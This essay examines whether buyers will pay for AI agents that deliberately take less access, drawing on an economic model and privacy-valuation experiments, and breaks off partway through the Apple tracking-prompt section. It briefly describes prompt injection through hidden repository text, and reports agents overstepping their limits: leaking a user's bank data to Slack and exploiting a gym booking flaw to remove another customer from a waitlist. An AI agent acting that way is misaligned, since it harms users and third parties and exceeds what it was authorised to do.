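# Will markets reward AI agents that deliberately take less access?

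## What taking less access means and when a buyer would choose it

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for a user by operating other software. Besides describing the flights to Lisbon, as a chatbot can, an agent can book one, pay for it and put it in the user's calendar. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) define agents as autonomous software that perceives, reasons and acts in digital environments on behalf of someone else, and they expect agents to send and receive money as well as messages. Tools, data sources and memory connect the model to the rest of the user's digital life.

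An agent with more access can do more for its user, but its errors also do more damage, and an attacker who takes control of it gains more. Some agents request less access than they could get, which makes them somewhat less useful. Whether they can compete with agents that request all the access they can get depends on what buyers notice, what sellers earn and who pays when something goes wrong.

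### The parts of access

Access consists of the data an agent can read, the actions it can take, the credentials it holds, and how long they last. An email agent, for example, might read one thread, the whole inbox, or the inbox plus every file in the attached drive. It might only draft replies, or also send, delete and forward messages. Its credential, the digital key that identifies it to the mail service, might open only the mailbox, or the calendar and files too. That key might expire in ten minutes or work until someone cancels it.

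An agent looking for last month's electricity bill needs to read email for about a minute and doesn't need to send any. The usual connection gives it far more access than that. Heaton (2026), in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, describes employees clicking Allow on a screen that asks for mail, calendar and files together, much as they would to connect a mileage tracker. Egbon (2026), in *Claude can help manage your email inbox*, says that letting an agent into the inbox is helpful and that the danger is in letting it send email without approval.

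The parts of an agent's access combine in ways that are hard to foresee. Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, gave a personal finance agent read-only access to his bank accounts and told it to report only to him, in a private group chat. On its first monthly run, the agent posted his balance, savings and biggest expenses to a channel with a similar name in his company's Slack, the workplace messaging service. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) traces the leak to agents sharing one cloud computer. Mac had connected Slack to one of his agents, and Heaton explains that all of them used the same connections. Read-only access to a bank account is nearly safe by itself, but this agent could also post what it read.

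A low-access agent is designed to ask for and keep less access than it could get, even where that makes it somewhat less useful. A broad-access agent is meant to be connected to most of a user's accounts, files or systems. Real products fall along a range with several dimensions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, which recipient or file the tool may touch, how much data comes back to the model, and how much authority a helper agent inherits.

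### Three ways of taking less

The simplest way to take less access is to build a narrower product. An email agent, for example, could read and draft messages but have no send function. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives similar examples: a weather feature does not need private email, and a summarising feature should not be able to send network requests unless the user authorises them. Such limits are easy to explain, but they also rule out every task that needs the missing access, which is probably why they are uncommon. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) reports that an agent typically has uniform access to all its tools, whether or not the task needs them. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, developers give agents broad tools and credentials at the start because flexibility makes agents commercially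 valuable.

A second way is to grant access for each task and withdraw it afterwards. This ideal, known in computer security as least privilege, dates from the 1970s. Companies settled for giving people permissions by job role because nobody could change an employee's permissions for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this is possible for agents, because their tasks arrive as text and software can work out the permissions needed from that text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for permissions to be tied to the current task and adjusted as the task changes.

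*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a coding example. A user connects an assistant to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, with an ordinary broad access token. The assistant can now use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository the user can open. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes two read-only tools. A token limited to those tools and that repository would be safer, but the user's next request is to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may concern another repository.

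The proposal gives an agent a small baseline of access plus temporary leases, within limits the owner sets in advance. Each lease draws on a budget that refills over time. In the paper's illustration, reading uses 1 unit of the budget, writing 3 and administering 9. The system forbids combining sensitive data, untrusted input, and a channel for sending things out or changing them. A lease uses half again as much budget when one of these three is present and three times as much when two are, and the system refuses to add the third. This is a design on paper, and how well it works in practice remains open. The obvious alternative is to ask the user to approve each action, but it has a known weakness, which is that users approve most requests. One vendor cited in the paper found that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

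The third way is to train the model not to take more access than the task needs. Models have room to improve. The ToolPrivBench test gives an agent six tools for each of 544 tasks, three ordinary and three more powerful than necessary. Any of the six can complete the task. To change an employee's manager, for instance, the agent can use the normal personnel form or write directly to the database, which skips every check. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error. Of eleven models, six picked an over-powerful tool prematurely in more than 30% of tasks.

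The benchmark's creators proposed retraining. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested a cheaper method on eight models, adding a note to each tool's description of how much power it carries. The notes cut premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, though on most models they mainly delayed that use until the ordinary tools had failed once. Combining the notes with a plain instruction to use the least power worked better, and in the best case raised the share of tasks that the model finished without any over-powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. The bigger models in the experiment, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were a generation old by then, so newer ones may behave differently.

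A model's restraint barely inconveniences its user, who loses no features and isn't interrupted by prompts. But that restraint is a behavioral tendency that can fail under pressure or manipulation. Withholding a credential prevents its misuse even if the agent is highly capable.

### Why less access limits harm

Six national cyber security agencies, from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, say in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. They advise organisations never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

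Mac's bank report was a mistake that involved no attacker. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in something the agent will read, and the agent follows it as though the user had written it. The agencies' example is a phishing email that gets a mail-monitoring agent to download malicious software. In the GitHub case, an instruction hidden in a public repository reportedly led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. Parkinson and colleagues note that a read-only token for one repository would have prevented this.

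Agents can also pursue a goal in ways nobody wanted. An agent told to keep a server running might switch off security updates because they cause restarts. In August 2026, an Australian asked OpenClaw, an agent program running Anthropic's Claude, to book a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software and reserved classes months earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the user had never requested the removal, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) says the agent could not undo it.

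Taking less access limits the damage an agent can do when its model goes wrong, which is useful because nobody can yet promise that it won't. It does not improve the model's judgment or make it harder to fool. The gym case also shows a limit of this method. The agent got part of its power by exploiting somebody else's faulty software, and trimming its official permissions might not have prevented that. Requiring the user's approval before any change on an outside service, or confining the agent to a sandbox, an enclosed environment it cannot act outside, would have been more likely to prevent it.

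### The buyer's condition

Suppose a buyer is choosing between two agents that differ only in access. The buyer picks the low-access agent if

θ·s·ΔL > V + f + Δp

ΔL is how much the low-access agent reduces expected loss, counting both how likely accidents are and how much harm they do. s is the share of that loss that would fall on the buyer, and θ is the fraction of that share the buyer notices when choosing. On the other side of the comparison, V is the value of the tasks the buyer gives up, f is the extra effort of approvals and settings, and Δp is the price of the low-access agent minus the price of the broad-access one.

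Society bears the whole of ΔL, whoever it lands on and whether or not anyone saw it coming. The price only moves money between buyer and seller. So if the two agents cost the same to supply, society gains from the low-access choice whenever

ΔL > V + f

The two conditions can be far apart, as an example with invented monthly figures illustrates. ΔL is $20, s is 0.6, θ is 0.5, V is $6, f is $2 and Δp is zero. Of the $20, $8 would fall on other people and $12 on the buyer, who notices half of that $12. The buyer therefore weighs $6 of safety against $8 of lost tasks and bother, and takes the broad-access agent, although society would be $12 better off if the buyer chose the one with less access. Buyers do take up broad-access agents. Meta's Muse, for example, found users quickly.

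Three separate changes to the invented case each reverse the decision.

| Change from the starting case | Safety the buyer counts | Cost of choosing low access | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.00 | $8 | Broad access |
| A label raises θ to 0.8 | $9.60 | $8 | Low access |
| The broad-access seller must pay the $8 loss to others and adds it to the price | $6.00 | $0 | Low access |
| Better engineering cuts V to $4 and f to zero | $6.00 | $4 | Low access |

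These remedies differ in what they can fix and what they require. A label informs buyers only about their own losses, so even a perfect one raises the left side to at most $12. If the low-access agent gave up $15 in tasks and effort, a fully informed buyer would still refuse it, although society would gain $5 from the switch. Charging the seller works even when buyers know nothing about the risk, because the price reflects it, but somebody has to trace the harm and prove it. Engineering requires neither an informed buyer nor a court, and it also raises the gain to society from $12 to $16.

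The condition can also rightly favour broad access. If the forgone tasks were worth $25 a month, the broad-access agent would be the right choice for everyone, even after counting the cost of accidents. The failure of a low-access product is therefore not necessarily a sign that the market is working badly.

The model is crude. It treats a small chance of a ruinous loss as equal to frequent small losses, though a cautious buyer would fear the ruinous loss more. θ also surely changes. After his leak, for example, Mac disconnected everything, including Google, calendars, banking and payments.

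### Losses that buyers cannot see or do not bear

There are reasons to expect θ to be low. Shahidi and colleagues think buyers will want to know where an agent fails, but sellers will struggle to tell them. They also find it unclear how demand turns into willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to gain a protection. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn that an agent may quietly serve its developer, a platform or an advertiser alongside its user. They call these parties "shadow principals", and users may have no way of detecting their influence.

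This can create a hidden-quality problem, in which buyers cannot tell safe products from unsafe ones and so will not pay more for safe ones. A buyer can see missing features and extra prompts but, as Mac discovered, cannot easily see which credentials the agent holds. A seller could remove some features, advertise restraint and keep the broad token. The better-informed buyer in the table valued the protection at $9.60. If that buyer believes only half of such advertisements, the protection has an expected value of $4.80, against $8 of real inconvenience, and the buyer again chooses the broad-access agent. Honest sellers then cannot recover what restraint costs them. Some give up, which gives buyers more reason to be suspicious. Economists call this a lemons market, after used cars whose faults only the seller knows.

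A lower s does damage even when buyers see everything. The person whom the agent dropped from the gym's waiting list had no part in choosing the agent, and neither the user nor the seller automatically paid for the lost place. This is third-party loss, meaning harm to people other than the agent's user and its seller. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that company incentives may not match the level of risk reduction that would be best for society, particularly where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A firm that spends heavily on safety also risks losing ground to a faster rival, and it is uncertain how well existing liability law will work when responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders and users. Tsoy (2026) finds a related gap in a formal model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, where the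 firm supplying the underlying AI model may underinvest in safety because others capture part of the benefit.

### Prices and defaults

So far Δp has been zero, which makes the low-access agent look better than it is. An agent that reads a user's mail, purchases and calendar gathers more information that advertisers will pay for than an agent that reads little. Shahidi and colleagues expect that some agents may be funded entirely by advertising, or given away by companies that profit from phones or deliveries. Stocker and Lehr suggest that advertisers may shift money from websites to developing agents, now that agents do the browsing.

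Suppose both agents cost the same to run, but the broad-access seller earns a hypothetical $5 a month from each user's data. Competition can then push its price $5 below its rival's, which makes Δp $5 and raises the buyer's cost of choosing low access to $13. Even a buyer who recognized all of their personal risk would value the added safety at only $12, so the label that worked before would no longer stop them from choosing the cheaper agent. Society would still be better off with the low-access choice, by $7 if the whole $5 counts as a social benefit and by more if it does not.

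This all assumes that the buyer compares options, but many people never do. They get the default, the setting that applies when the user does nothing, so whoever sets it in effect chooses for them. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from agents that a platform supplies. The platform's agent has convenient defaults and needs little set-up, but it is harder for outsiders to inspect. Heaton writes that in most Microsoft 365 installations, nothing stops an employee from connecting a personal agent to work email.

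Defaults can matter even to buyers who compare their options. Suppose the $2 of effort in the starting case is entirely the bother of changing a setting. Broad access gives the buyer $6 of extra tasks but adds $6 of noticed risk. These cancel out, so switching in either direction isn't worth the $2 of effort. The buyer therefore keeps whichever level of access is the default, even though their views on risk are the same in both cases.

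### How far evidence about privacy carries over

Agents are new, and there is little direct evidence on what people will give up to limit their access. There is a good deal more evidence on what people will give up for privacy, from experiments, products and changed settings. Its findings about attention, trust and defaults should carry over fairly well, because privacy buyers face several of the same obstacles. They must judge a risk they cannot see, take the seller's word about what happens out of sight, and deal with default settings.

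Privacy, though, concerns who sees data, while access also concerns what an agent can do. An agent that runs on the user's own computer and sends nothing to its maker is excellent for privacy, but it can still delete the user's files or email the wrong person. Another agent might only be able to answer questions about one document while its maker keeps a record of every word. Paying for privacy is therefore not evidence that a buyer wants an agent that can do less. Agent accidents may also be easier to notice than privacy losses. A leaked profile can circulate for years without its subject knowing, whereas Mac heard of the accident from his head of product. If that is typical, θ could be higher for agents than privacy studies suggest.

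Lost usefulness makes buyers less likely to choose an agent with less access, and this may well be the larger difference. A buyer gets the same book from a shop that keeps fewer records, but an agent without permission to open the inbox can't sort it, and one without permission to send email leaves its user to send every reply.

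## What people paid for privacy in shopping experiments

In a shopping experiment, researchers can present two offers that differ only in price and the personal data they require. A buyer who chooses the more private offer gives up no features and spends almost no extra effort, so V and f in the buyer's condition are close to zero. The buyer should choose privacy whenever the loss they notice, θ·s·ΔL, exceeds the price difference, Δp. These experiments therefore give a fairly clean measure of what people will pay for protection alone.

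### A euro off a DVD

*Unwillingness to Pay for Privacy* (Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch, 2010) describes a simple experiment in which participants could buy at most one DVD from either of two online shops. The shops were the same except that one always asked for more sensitive personal data. Almost all buyers used that shop when it charged one euro less, and they used both shops equally often when the prices were equal.

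The even split is the more informative result. With no money at stake, even buyers who only slightly disliked the extra questions should have chosen the other shop, so if many buyers had felt that way, it would have won a clear majority. Random choice would produce roughly the same even split. The buyers may never have compared what the shops asked for, or they may have compared and thought the extra answers harmless. The difference matters to sellers of low-access agents, because a clearer label could help buyers who hadn't compared but would do little for those who didn't mind.

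The comparison covers only people who bought something. Anyone put off by both shops could keep their money, and would not appear in it.

### Ratings that buyers could see

In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2011) tested whether buyers behave differently when they can see how shops compare on privacy. They used a shopping search engine, Privacy Finder, that showed a small four-box meter beside shops in its results. More green boxes meant that the shop's privacy policy better matched the user's preferences.

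Participants bought a pack of batteries and a vibrator from real websites with their own credit cards. Each received $45 and kept whatever they didn't spend, so paying more for privacy left them with less money. One group saw meters that they knew rated privacy. Another saw the same meters but was told they rated accessibility for disabled people, and a third saw no meters.

INFORMS, the professional society that publishes the journal, reported the results in a press release, *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011). Of the participants who saw privacy ratings, 47.4% bought their batteries from a high-privacy site, against 5.6% of those who saw no meters. For the vibrator, the shares were 33.3% and zero. The accessibility group also bought significantly fewer batteries from high-privacy sites, so green boxes alone don't explain the difference. In another phase, participants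 paid an average of 59 cents more for batteries from shops with better privacy, a premium of roughly 4% on products that cost about $15 on average.

These buyers were not typical. In an earlier version of the paper, Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2007) explain that they designed the study for people already concerned about privacy, because they assumed the tool would help only such people. They expected ratings to matter more for the sensitive purchase, but the increase was larger for batteries (42 percentage points) than for the vibrator (33). The meters summarised shops' own published privacy policies, so a shop that broke its policy would have kept its green boxes.

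Still, the study is decent evidence that θ can rise a lot when somebody does the comparing for the buyer. It also makes the DVD result look less conclusive, though the two results aren't fully consistent. The DVD buyers had to supply the extra data themselves, so they almost certainly noticed the questions, but they had no rating showing that one shop was worse.

### Two dollars for an anonymous gift card

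Buyers who clearly see a difference in privacy may still not have one fixed price for it. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein showed this in *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), using an experiment at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. Over three weekend days, their assistants asked women entering two clothing stores to fill in a short survey about spending money. The survey was a decoy for the real experiment, which tested which gift card 349 women would choose as their reward.

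One card held $10 and was anonymous, while the other held $12 but let the researchers link purchases to the shopper's name. Some women received the anonymous card and could swap it for the tracked one, and others received the tracked card and could swap it for the anonymous one. Two other groups started with neither card and chose between them, with the cards described in a different order for each group.

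| How the choice began | Took the anonymous $10 card | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the anonymous card | 37 of 71 | 52.1% |
| Holding neither, anonymous card described first | 35 of 83 | 42.2% |
| Holding neither, tracked card described first | 16 of 60 | 26.7% |
| Holding the tracked card | 6 of 62 | 9.7% |

Every woman in the table could choose between $10 with anonymity and $12 without it. Because the cards were assigned at random, standard economic theory predicts that about the same share would choose anonymity in each row. Instead, the women who already had anonymity were five times as likely to end up with it as those who had to give up $2 to get it. The order in which the options were described seems to have mattered too, though the difference between 42.2% and 26.7% narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

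The women did understand the offer. In a fifth group, where the anonymous card was also the one worth $12, 95.7% took it. Swapping was also easy, because both bins of cards were within arm's reach. In the previous section's example of defaults, $2 worth of effort kept buyers where they started. Here the starting point had a large effect even though switching took almost no effort.

Willingness to accept (WTA), the counterpart of willingness to pay (WTP), is the least a person would take to give up a protection they already have. A woman who kept the anonymous card had a WTA of at least $2, while one who kept the tracked card had a WTP below about $2. WTA is usually higher than WTP for ordinary goods as well, and the best-supported explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. Acquisti and his coauthors also mention a colleague's suggestion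 that people may refuse a low offer for their data to show that their dignity is not for sale.

To compare privacy with other goods, the researchers assumed that each woman valued anonymity at either $2 or nothing. The average value then comes to $1.04 among those who started with the anonymous card and 19 cents among those who started with the tracked one, a ratio of 5.47. The average ratio in earlier studies of ordinary private goods was 2.92. I would not rely on the exact figure of 5.47, because the experiment tested only one price, and a woman who refused $2 might have accepted $3 or demanded $50.

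The experiment is therefore a reason to doubt any single "value of privacy", however precise. At a price of $2, about a tenth or about half of shoppers want anonymity, depending on which option they start with, so a seller needs to know the starting point before using either figure. This also makes the spread of earlier estimates less surprising. Acquisti and colleagues cite one estimate of $30.49 to $44.62 for protection against errors, improper access and secondary use of data, and others from a few cents to slightly over $30 for protection from telemarketers.

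Few of the women who chose anonymity seem to have had a particular danger in mind. They wrote that they didn't want to give their name or be linked to their purchases, and only one said that the card seemed safer. Later spending also gives a little reason to doubt that they had calculated carefully. The researchers recorded eight purchases at Victoria's Secret, a lingerie chain where one might expect anonymity to matter most, and all eight were on tracked cards, though so few purchases prove little.

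### Five dollars or eighty

Researchers can ask about larger sums and more kinds of data in surveys, because nobody has to pay. For *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (2019), Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein surveyed 2,416 Americans. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep their data private but demand $80 a month to give up that privacy.

In the previous section's invented example, choosing the low-access agent cost the buyer $8 a month in lost tasks and effort. Depending on the starting point they were asked from, the same buyer could value protection at $5 and refuse that trade, or at $80 and accept it.

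The $80 figure is more doubtful than the $5 figure, because people's budgets limit what they can offer to pay but nothing limits what they can demand in a survey. Some people may have named a large sum because they didn't want to sell at all. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* reports a similar refusal in a 2025 survey, where Americans were unwilling to share personal data to get personalised chatbot features, even when the researchers valued the features at $200. None of the respondents had tried the features and then lost them.

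In *How Much Is Privacy Worth Around the World and Across Platforms?* (2020), Jeffrey Prince and Scott Wallsten asked people in the United States, Germany and four Latin American countries to choose between hypothetical services. Germans put the highest value on privacy. On average, people wanted $8.44 a month to let a bank share their balance, but only $1.82 to let a phone company share their location. People might therefore resist an agent that reads their bank statements more than one that uses their location.

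*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) used similar choices to estimate the dollar value users place on AI assistants' data practices. Each of 1,999 American users saw six pairs of imaginary subscription plans. The plans varied at random in price and in whether people at the company read conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

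The method infers values from trade-offs, so nobody has to name a price. Suppose that a plan's appeal is

U = β₁·review + β₂·training + β₃·ads + β₄·price + chance

where each β is the weight that users give to a feature. The value of avoiding human review is then β₁ divided by β₄, the price increase that would cancel out its benefit. In Zou's data, an extra dollar a month cut a plan's chance of being chosen by about one percentage point, and removing human review raised it by 11.6 points. That works out at $11.20 a month. Users would pay $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and only $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. For highly sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human review rose to $15.24.

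These are averages from choices between imaginary plans, and Zou left out the cases where a user rejected both. Only 18% of the users said they had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. Users can't buy a plan that nobody sells or that they have never heard of, so the $11.20 could still be right. But a start-up that budgeted for $11.20 from every user would be taking a large risk.

### An AI assistant that might leak

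The experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) again involved real money. It offered 610 participants an AI shopping assistant. Each participant could take a standard basket of products worth 20 coins or let the AI personalise the basket, which made it worth 35. Fifty coins were worth one dollar. To use the AI, a participant had to hand over three pieces of personal information. If these leaked, a seller's pricing algorithm would receive them and charge the participant 30 coins more in a later purchase.

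One group of participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%. For them, the AI basket was worth an average of 35 − 0.3 × 30 = 26 coins, six more than the standard basket. Another group knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%. Even at 50%, the AI basket was worth an average of 20 coins, the same as the standard basket, so a person in either group who cared only about average winnings had no reason to refuse the AI.

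Some participants in each set faced no leak. They gave the AI the same kind of data and risked the same 30 coins, but a lottery decided whether they lost the coins. The difference between them and the others shows how much people dislike a leak beyond the money it costs.

When participants knew the risk was 30%, about half used the AI, whether they faced a leak or a lottery. The threat of a leak therefore made no measurable difference, and those who refused to use the AI seem mostly to have disliked gambling. When the risk was vaguer, 56% of the lottery group used the AI, compared with 42% of those who might leak answers about their preferences and 34% of those who might leak their age, gender and income range. The gap between 42% and 34% could easily be due to chance.

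Erlei and colleagues suggest that vagueness may matter only for leaks because people assume the chance of a leak is near the top of the range. The AI's financial advantage then almost vanishes, and even a slight dislike of being betrayed can tip the choice. The risk from agents is also vague, since no seller can tell a buyer the probability that a planted instruction will take over their email. If the explanation is right, this could help low-access agents. But the researchers told everyone in the experiment that a leak might happen and what it would cost, and a buyer who never thinks about the danger won't assume it is likely.

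### Bidding for a guarantee

The participants then bid for a label that guaranteed no leak in a second round. Erlei and colleagues used a method that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964. It is incentive-compatible, which means that people do best by bidding what the label is worth to them. People tend to answer carelessly when they are only asked what they would pay, and they tend to offer too little in an ordinary sale.

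In this method, the participant states a bid and a computer draws a price at random. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the participant buys at the drawn price. Otherwise they buy nothing and pay nothing. If the label is worth 12 coins to someone and they bid 5, a price of 8 means they miss a purchase that would have left them 4 coins better off. If they bid 20 and the price is 18, they pay 6 coins more than the label is worth to them. A bid of 12 avoids both mistakes, because the bid determines only whether they buy, not the price.

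The logic of this kind of bidding isn't obvious to first-time bidders. *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment with personalised AI models, used a variant in which people bid for weekly subscriptions to AI assistants and paid the provider's cost price if their bid covered it. Its instructions included a warning that bidding too low or too high could leave people worse off, and participants had to work through two comprehension checks.

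In the leak experiment, the AI basket was worth 35 coins, and anyone who paid more than 15 for safety would have done better with the free standard basket. People who had used the AI offered 17.7 coins on average and non-users offered 13.6, although the users should have bid less because they had already shown that they could live with the risk. Erlei and colleagues conclude that people will overpay for certainty about privacy, and that credible labels might therefore pay for themselves.

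That conclusion looks too strong. The overbidding came only from people who had used the AI, and it amounted to about five cents. Average bids also hardly differed between the leak and lottery groups, even though the lottery group was bidding to avoid a surcharge unrelated to privacy. The bids look more like paying to escape an unpleasant gamble than paying for privacy. The computer also accepted bids from 0 to 30, so a confused participant who picked the middle would have bid 15, the highest bid that made sense.

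Better evidence that people dislike leaks came afterwards, when participants learned what had happened to them and could revise their bids. Those whose data had leaked raised their bids by about 3 to 4 coins, while those who had only lost the lottery barely changed theirs. People seem to give more weight to harm that has already happened than to harm described to them, as Mac did when he disconnected his agents. Yet people who had suffered a leak were also much more likely than others to use the AI in the second round. This must be partly because only people who chose the AI in the first round could suffer a leak.

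In that second round, 80% of participants with the label used the AI, against 43% of those without. High bidders were more likely to win the label, so their enthusiasm explains some of this difference. But the result suggests that a guarantee can increase demand for the product that uses the data. The label removed the danger but kept the personalisation. In the buyer's condition, that is like the engineering remedy, which reduces risk with little loss of usefulness. A low-access agent that drops features is less attractive to its buyer. Buyers also have to be convinced that a real label is true, which is a problem for official labelling schemes for connected devices too.

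### The privacy paradox and its critics

People say they are concerned about privacy but do little to protect it, a gap researchers call the privacy paradox. Some writers apply the economic principle of revealed preference and conclude that people who hand over their data for small rewards must not value privacy much, and that the market already gives them what they want. One could likewise argue that if few people pay for agents that take less access, few people want them.

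Acquisti and colleagues object that a choice can't reveal a settled preference if it depends on which card the person already holds. Half of the women with an anonymous card turned down $2 for their data, while a tenth of those with a tracked card gave up $2 to protect it. Nobody can say which group acted on its true preference. The objection is a good one, but it gives no more support to the claim that people secretly care a great deal about privacy than to the claim that they don't care.

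A second objection is that people don't know enough to act on their concern. More than 80% of the users in Zou's survey worried about how companies use their conversations, but roughly 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on those conversations. Users who did know had adopted an average of 0.34 more of five protective tools, such as temporary chats or history deletion, than users who didn't. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more tools. Zou concludes that privacy behaviour is limited by what people know, not by what they prefer.

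The privacy meter experiment supports that view. Zou's figures are weaker support, since people may look up the policy because they already want to protect themselves. All the factors in Zou's analysis together explain only 18% of the variation in how many tools people use. The DVD buyers typed in the extra data themselves, so they did not lack information in any simple sense.

A company selling a low-access agent needs to predict what people will do when offered its product, so the dispute over their true preferences matters less to it than to a regulator. If people already use a broad-access agent, they are in the position of the women with the tracked card, and the relevant figures are 9.7% and $5. If they first get a low-access agent through a phone or an employer, 52.1% and $80 may be closer. Even a tenth of a large market can support a business. An earlier draft of the gift-card paper,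 *What is privacy worth?* (2010), reported that valuations of privacy do not follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution. An average may therefore describe few actual buyers.

### From gift cards to agents

These experiments probably understate demand for low-access agents in one respect, because the sums were tiny. Shoppers gave up $2, a euro or 59 cents, and a leak in the AI experiment cost 60 cents, whereas an agent with the wrong access can empty a mailbox or publish a bank balance. People may not think hard about $2, and the surveys suggest that they value protection more when the data are sensitive.

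The experiments may also overstate how much people would pay for privacy. Erlei and colleagues told participants what a leak would cost and required them to answer four comprehension questions correctly before taking part. Privacy Finder put its ratings next to the products. Buyers of agents rarely get such help, and they usually discover the harm only after it has happened. An experiment that explains the danger sets θ high before anyone chooses.

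The largest difference is that the private option in these experiments never left people unable to do something they wanted done. Both gift cards worked in the same shops, and both DVD shops sold the same films. Erlei and colleagues came closest to charging people for caution, but a refusal cost only 15 coins, or 30 cents.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, give a rough idea of how much that might matter. They asked 289 American adults with experience of AI about 45 tasks that an agent could do, from booking travel to managing money. Each person judged nine of them. The median answer was $5 a month to automate one task, and about 30% of answers were zero. If the values of several tasks add up, which is a very rough assumption, a low-access agent that couldn't do three of them would lose $15 of value a month, more than the $11.20 that Zou's users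 would pay to keep human reviewers out of their conversations.

Privacy concern did not predict how much of a task people wanted to hand over, after the researchers accounted for trust in the AI, expected savings and other factors. Trust was by far the strongest predictor. Wheeler and colleagues conclude from written answers that people often want an agent to do much of the work while they keep the final say. One participant wanted an agent to ask for approval before confirming any appointment. But the researchers found that only 8.8% of usable answers explicitly asked for review, approval or some other control. The survey was hypothetical and put prices on agents as a whole, and most participants viewed AI favorably.

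### The price of a permission

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to put a price on an agent's permissions directly. The closest work asks what people would allow, without involving money. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) asked participants which data an imaginary personal assistant could share with apps. A quarter of the 20 permission questions included data that the task didn't need, to see how people would respond to mistakes or manipulation. According to *PrivacySIM* (2026), the study had 203 American participants, who could choose always to share, never to share, or one of two options to be asked again next time. Participants lost nothing by refusing, because the assistant didn't exist.

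*Delegation and Oversight* (2026) models a provider that sells AI products with different prices, supervision tools, and limits on how much the AI may do alone. This is close to a market for access, but it is theoretical, and nobody has yet measured what buyers would pay for a stricter limit.

The missing experiment would not be very hard to run. Researchers could give people a working email agent for a month, with half starting on an agent that can send messages and half on one that can only draft them. The bidding method could then measure how much money the first group would accept to lose the sending permission and how much the second would pay to gain it. Those bids would combine the value of the lost task with fear of what the agent might send. To separate the two, another group could use agents that do the same tasks but hold different credentials, such as a key to one folder or a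 key to the whole mailbox. Any price people put on that difference would reflect access alone.

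## Apple's tracking prompt and the effect of defaults

The gift-card experiment changed the starting point for a few hundred shoppers. In April 2021, Apple changed it for iPhone owners worldwide, without charging them for the extra privacy or waiting for them to ask for it. The results are good evidence of what happens when the company that controls a setting decides how people will make a choice.

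Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a random number that apps can read. If a game and a shopping app both read it, an advertising company can tell that the player and the shopper are the same person. Apple introduced the identifier in 2012 with a setting called Limit Ad Tracking, according to Rijo's *Explaining App Tracking Transparency* (2026). Apps could read the number unless the user found that setting and switched it on.

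App Tracking Transparency (ATT) reversed this. Since 26 April 2021, apps have had to show a prompt before tracking a user across other companies' apps and websites. The prompt has one button to allow tracking and another labelled "Ask App Not to Track", and each app can show it only once. Unless the user agrees, the phone returns zeros instead of the identifier. Users can also refuse all apps at once in the phone's settings, which stops apps from asking.

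Apple also forbids apps from rewarding users who agree or withholding features from those who refuse, so users lose almost nothing by refusing. Apple bans fingerprinting too, which means recognising a phone by its particular combination of technical details. This ban is harder to enforce than the block on the identifier, which the phone itself replaces with zeros. In *Goodbye Tracking?*, Kollnig and colleagues (2022) studied 1,759 apps and found that the share able to read the identifier fell from 50.8% to 24.7%, but many apps could still collect enough device information for fingerprinting.

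### How many people agreed

The best measurements come from *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* (Kraft, Skiera and Koschella, 2023), which used records from a company that bids for advertising space in apps. The company sees about 30 billion ad impressions a day, an impression being one ad offered for display to one user. The share of American impressions on Apple devices that advertisers could track fell from 73% before ATT to 18% afterwards. On Android phones, where nothing comparable had changed, the share was about 94% on both dates compared, so a general shift in attitudes is unlikely to explain the drop. Tracking fell in all 19 countries in the study, with the smallest drop in Indonesia, at about 24 percentage points.

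Kraft and colleagues break the rate into four parts:

tracking rate = a · d · q · g

Here a is the share of users who are adults, since apps may not track children. d is the share of those adults who have not refused all tracking in the phone's settings, q is the share of the remainder whom apps ask, and g is the share of those asked who agree. Before ATT, apps needed no permission, so q and g were both 1. The American figures for the first and last days of the study are

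1 April 2021: 0.93 × 0.79 × 1 × 1 ≈ 0.73

31 March 2022: 0.93 × 0.54 × 0.93 × 0.36 ≈ 0.17

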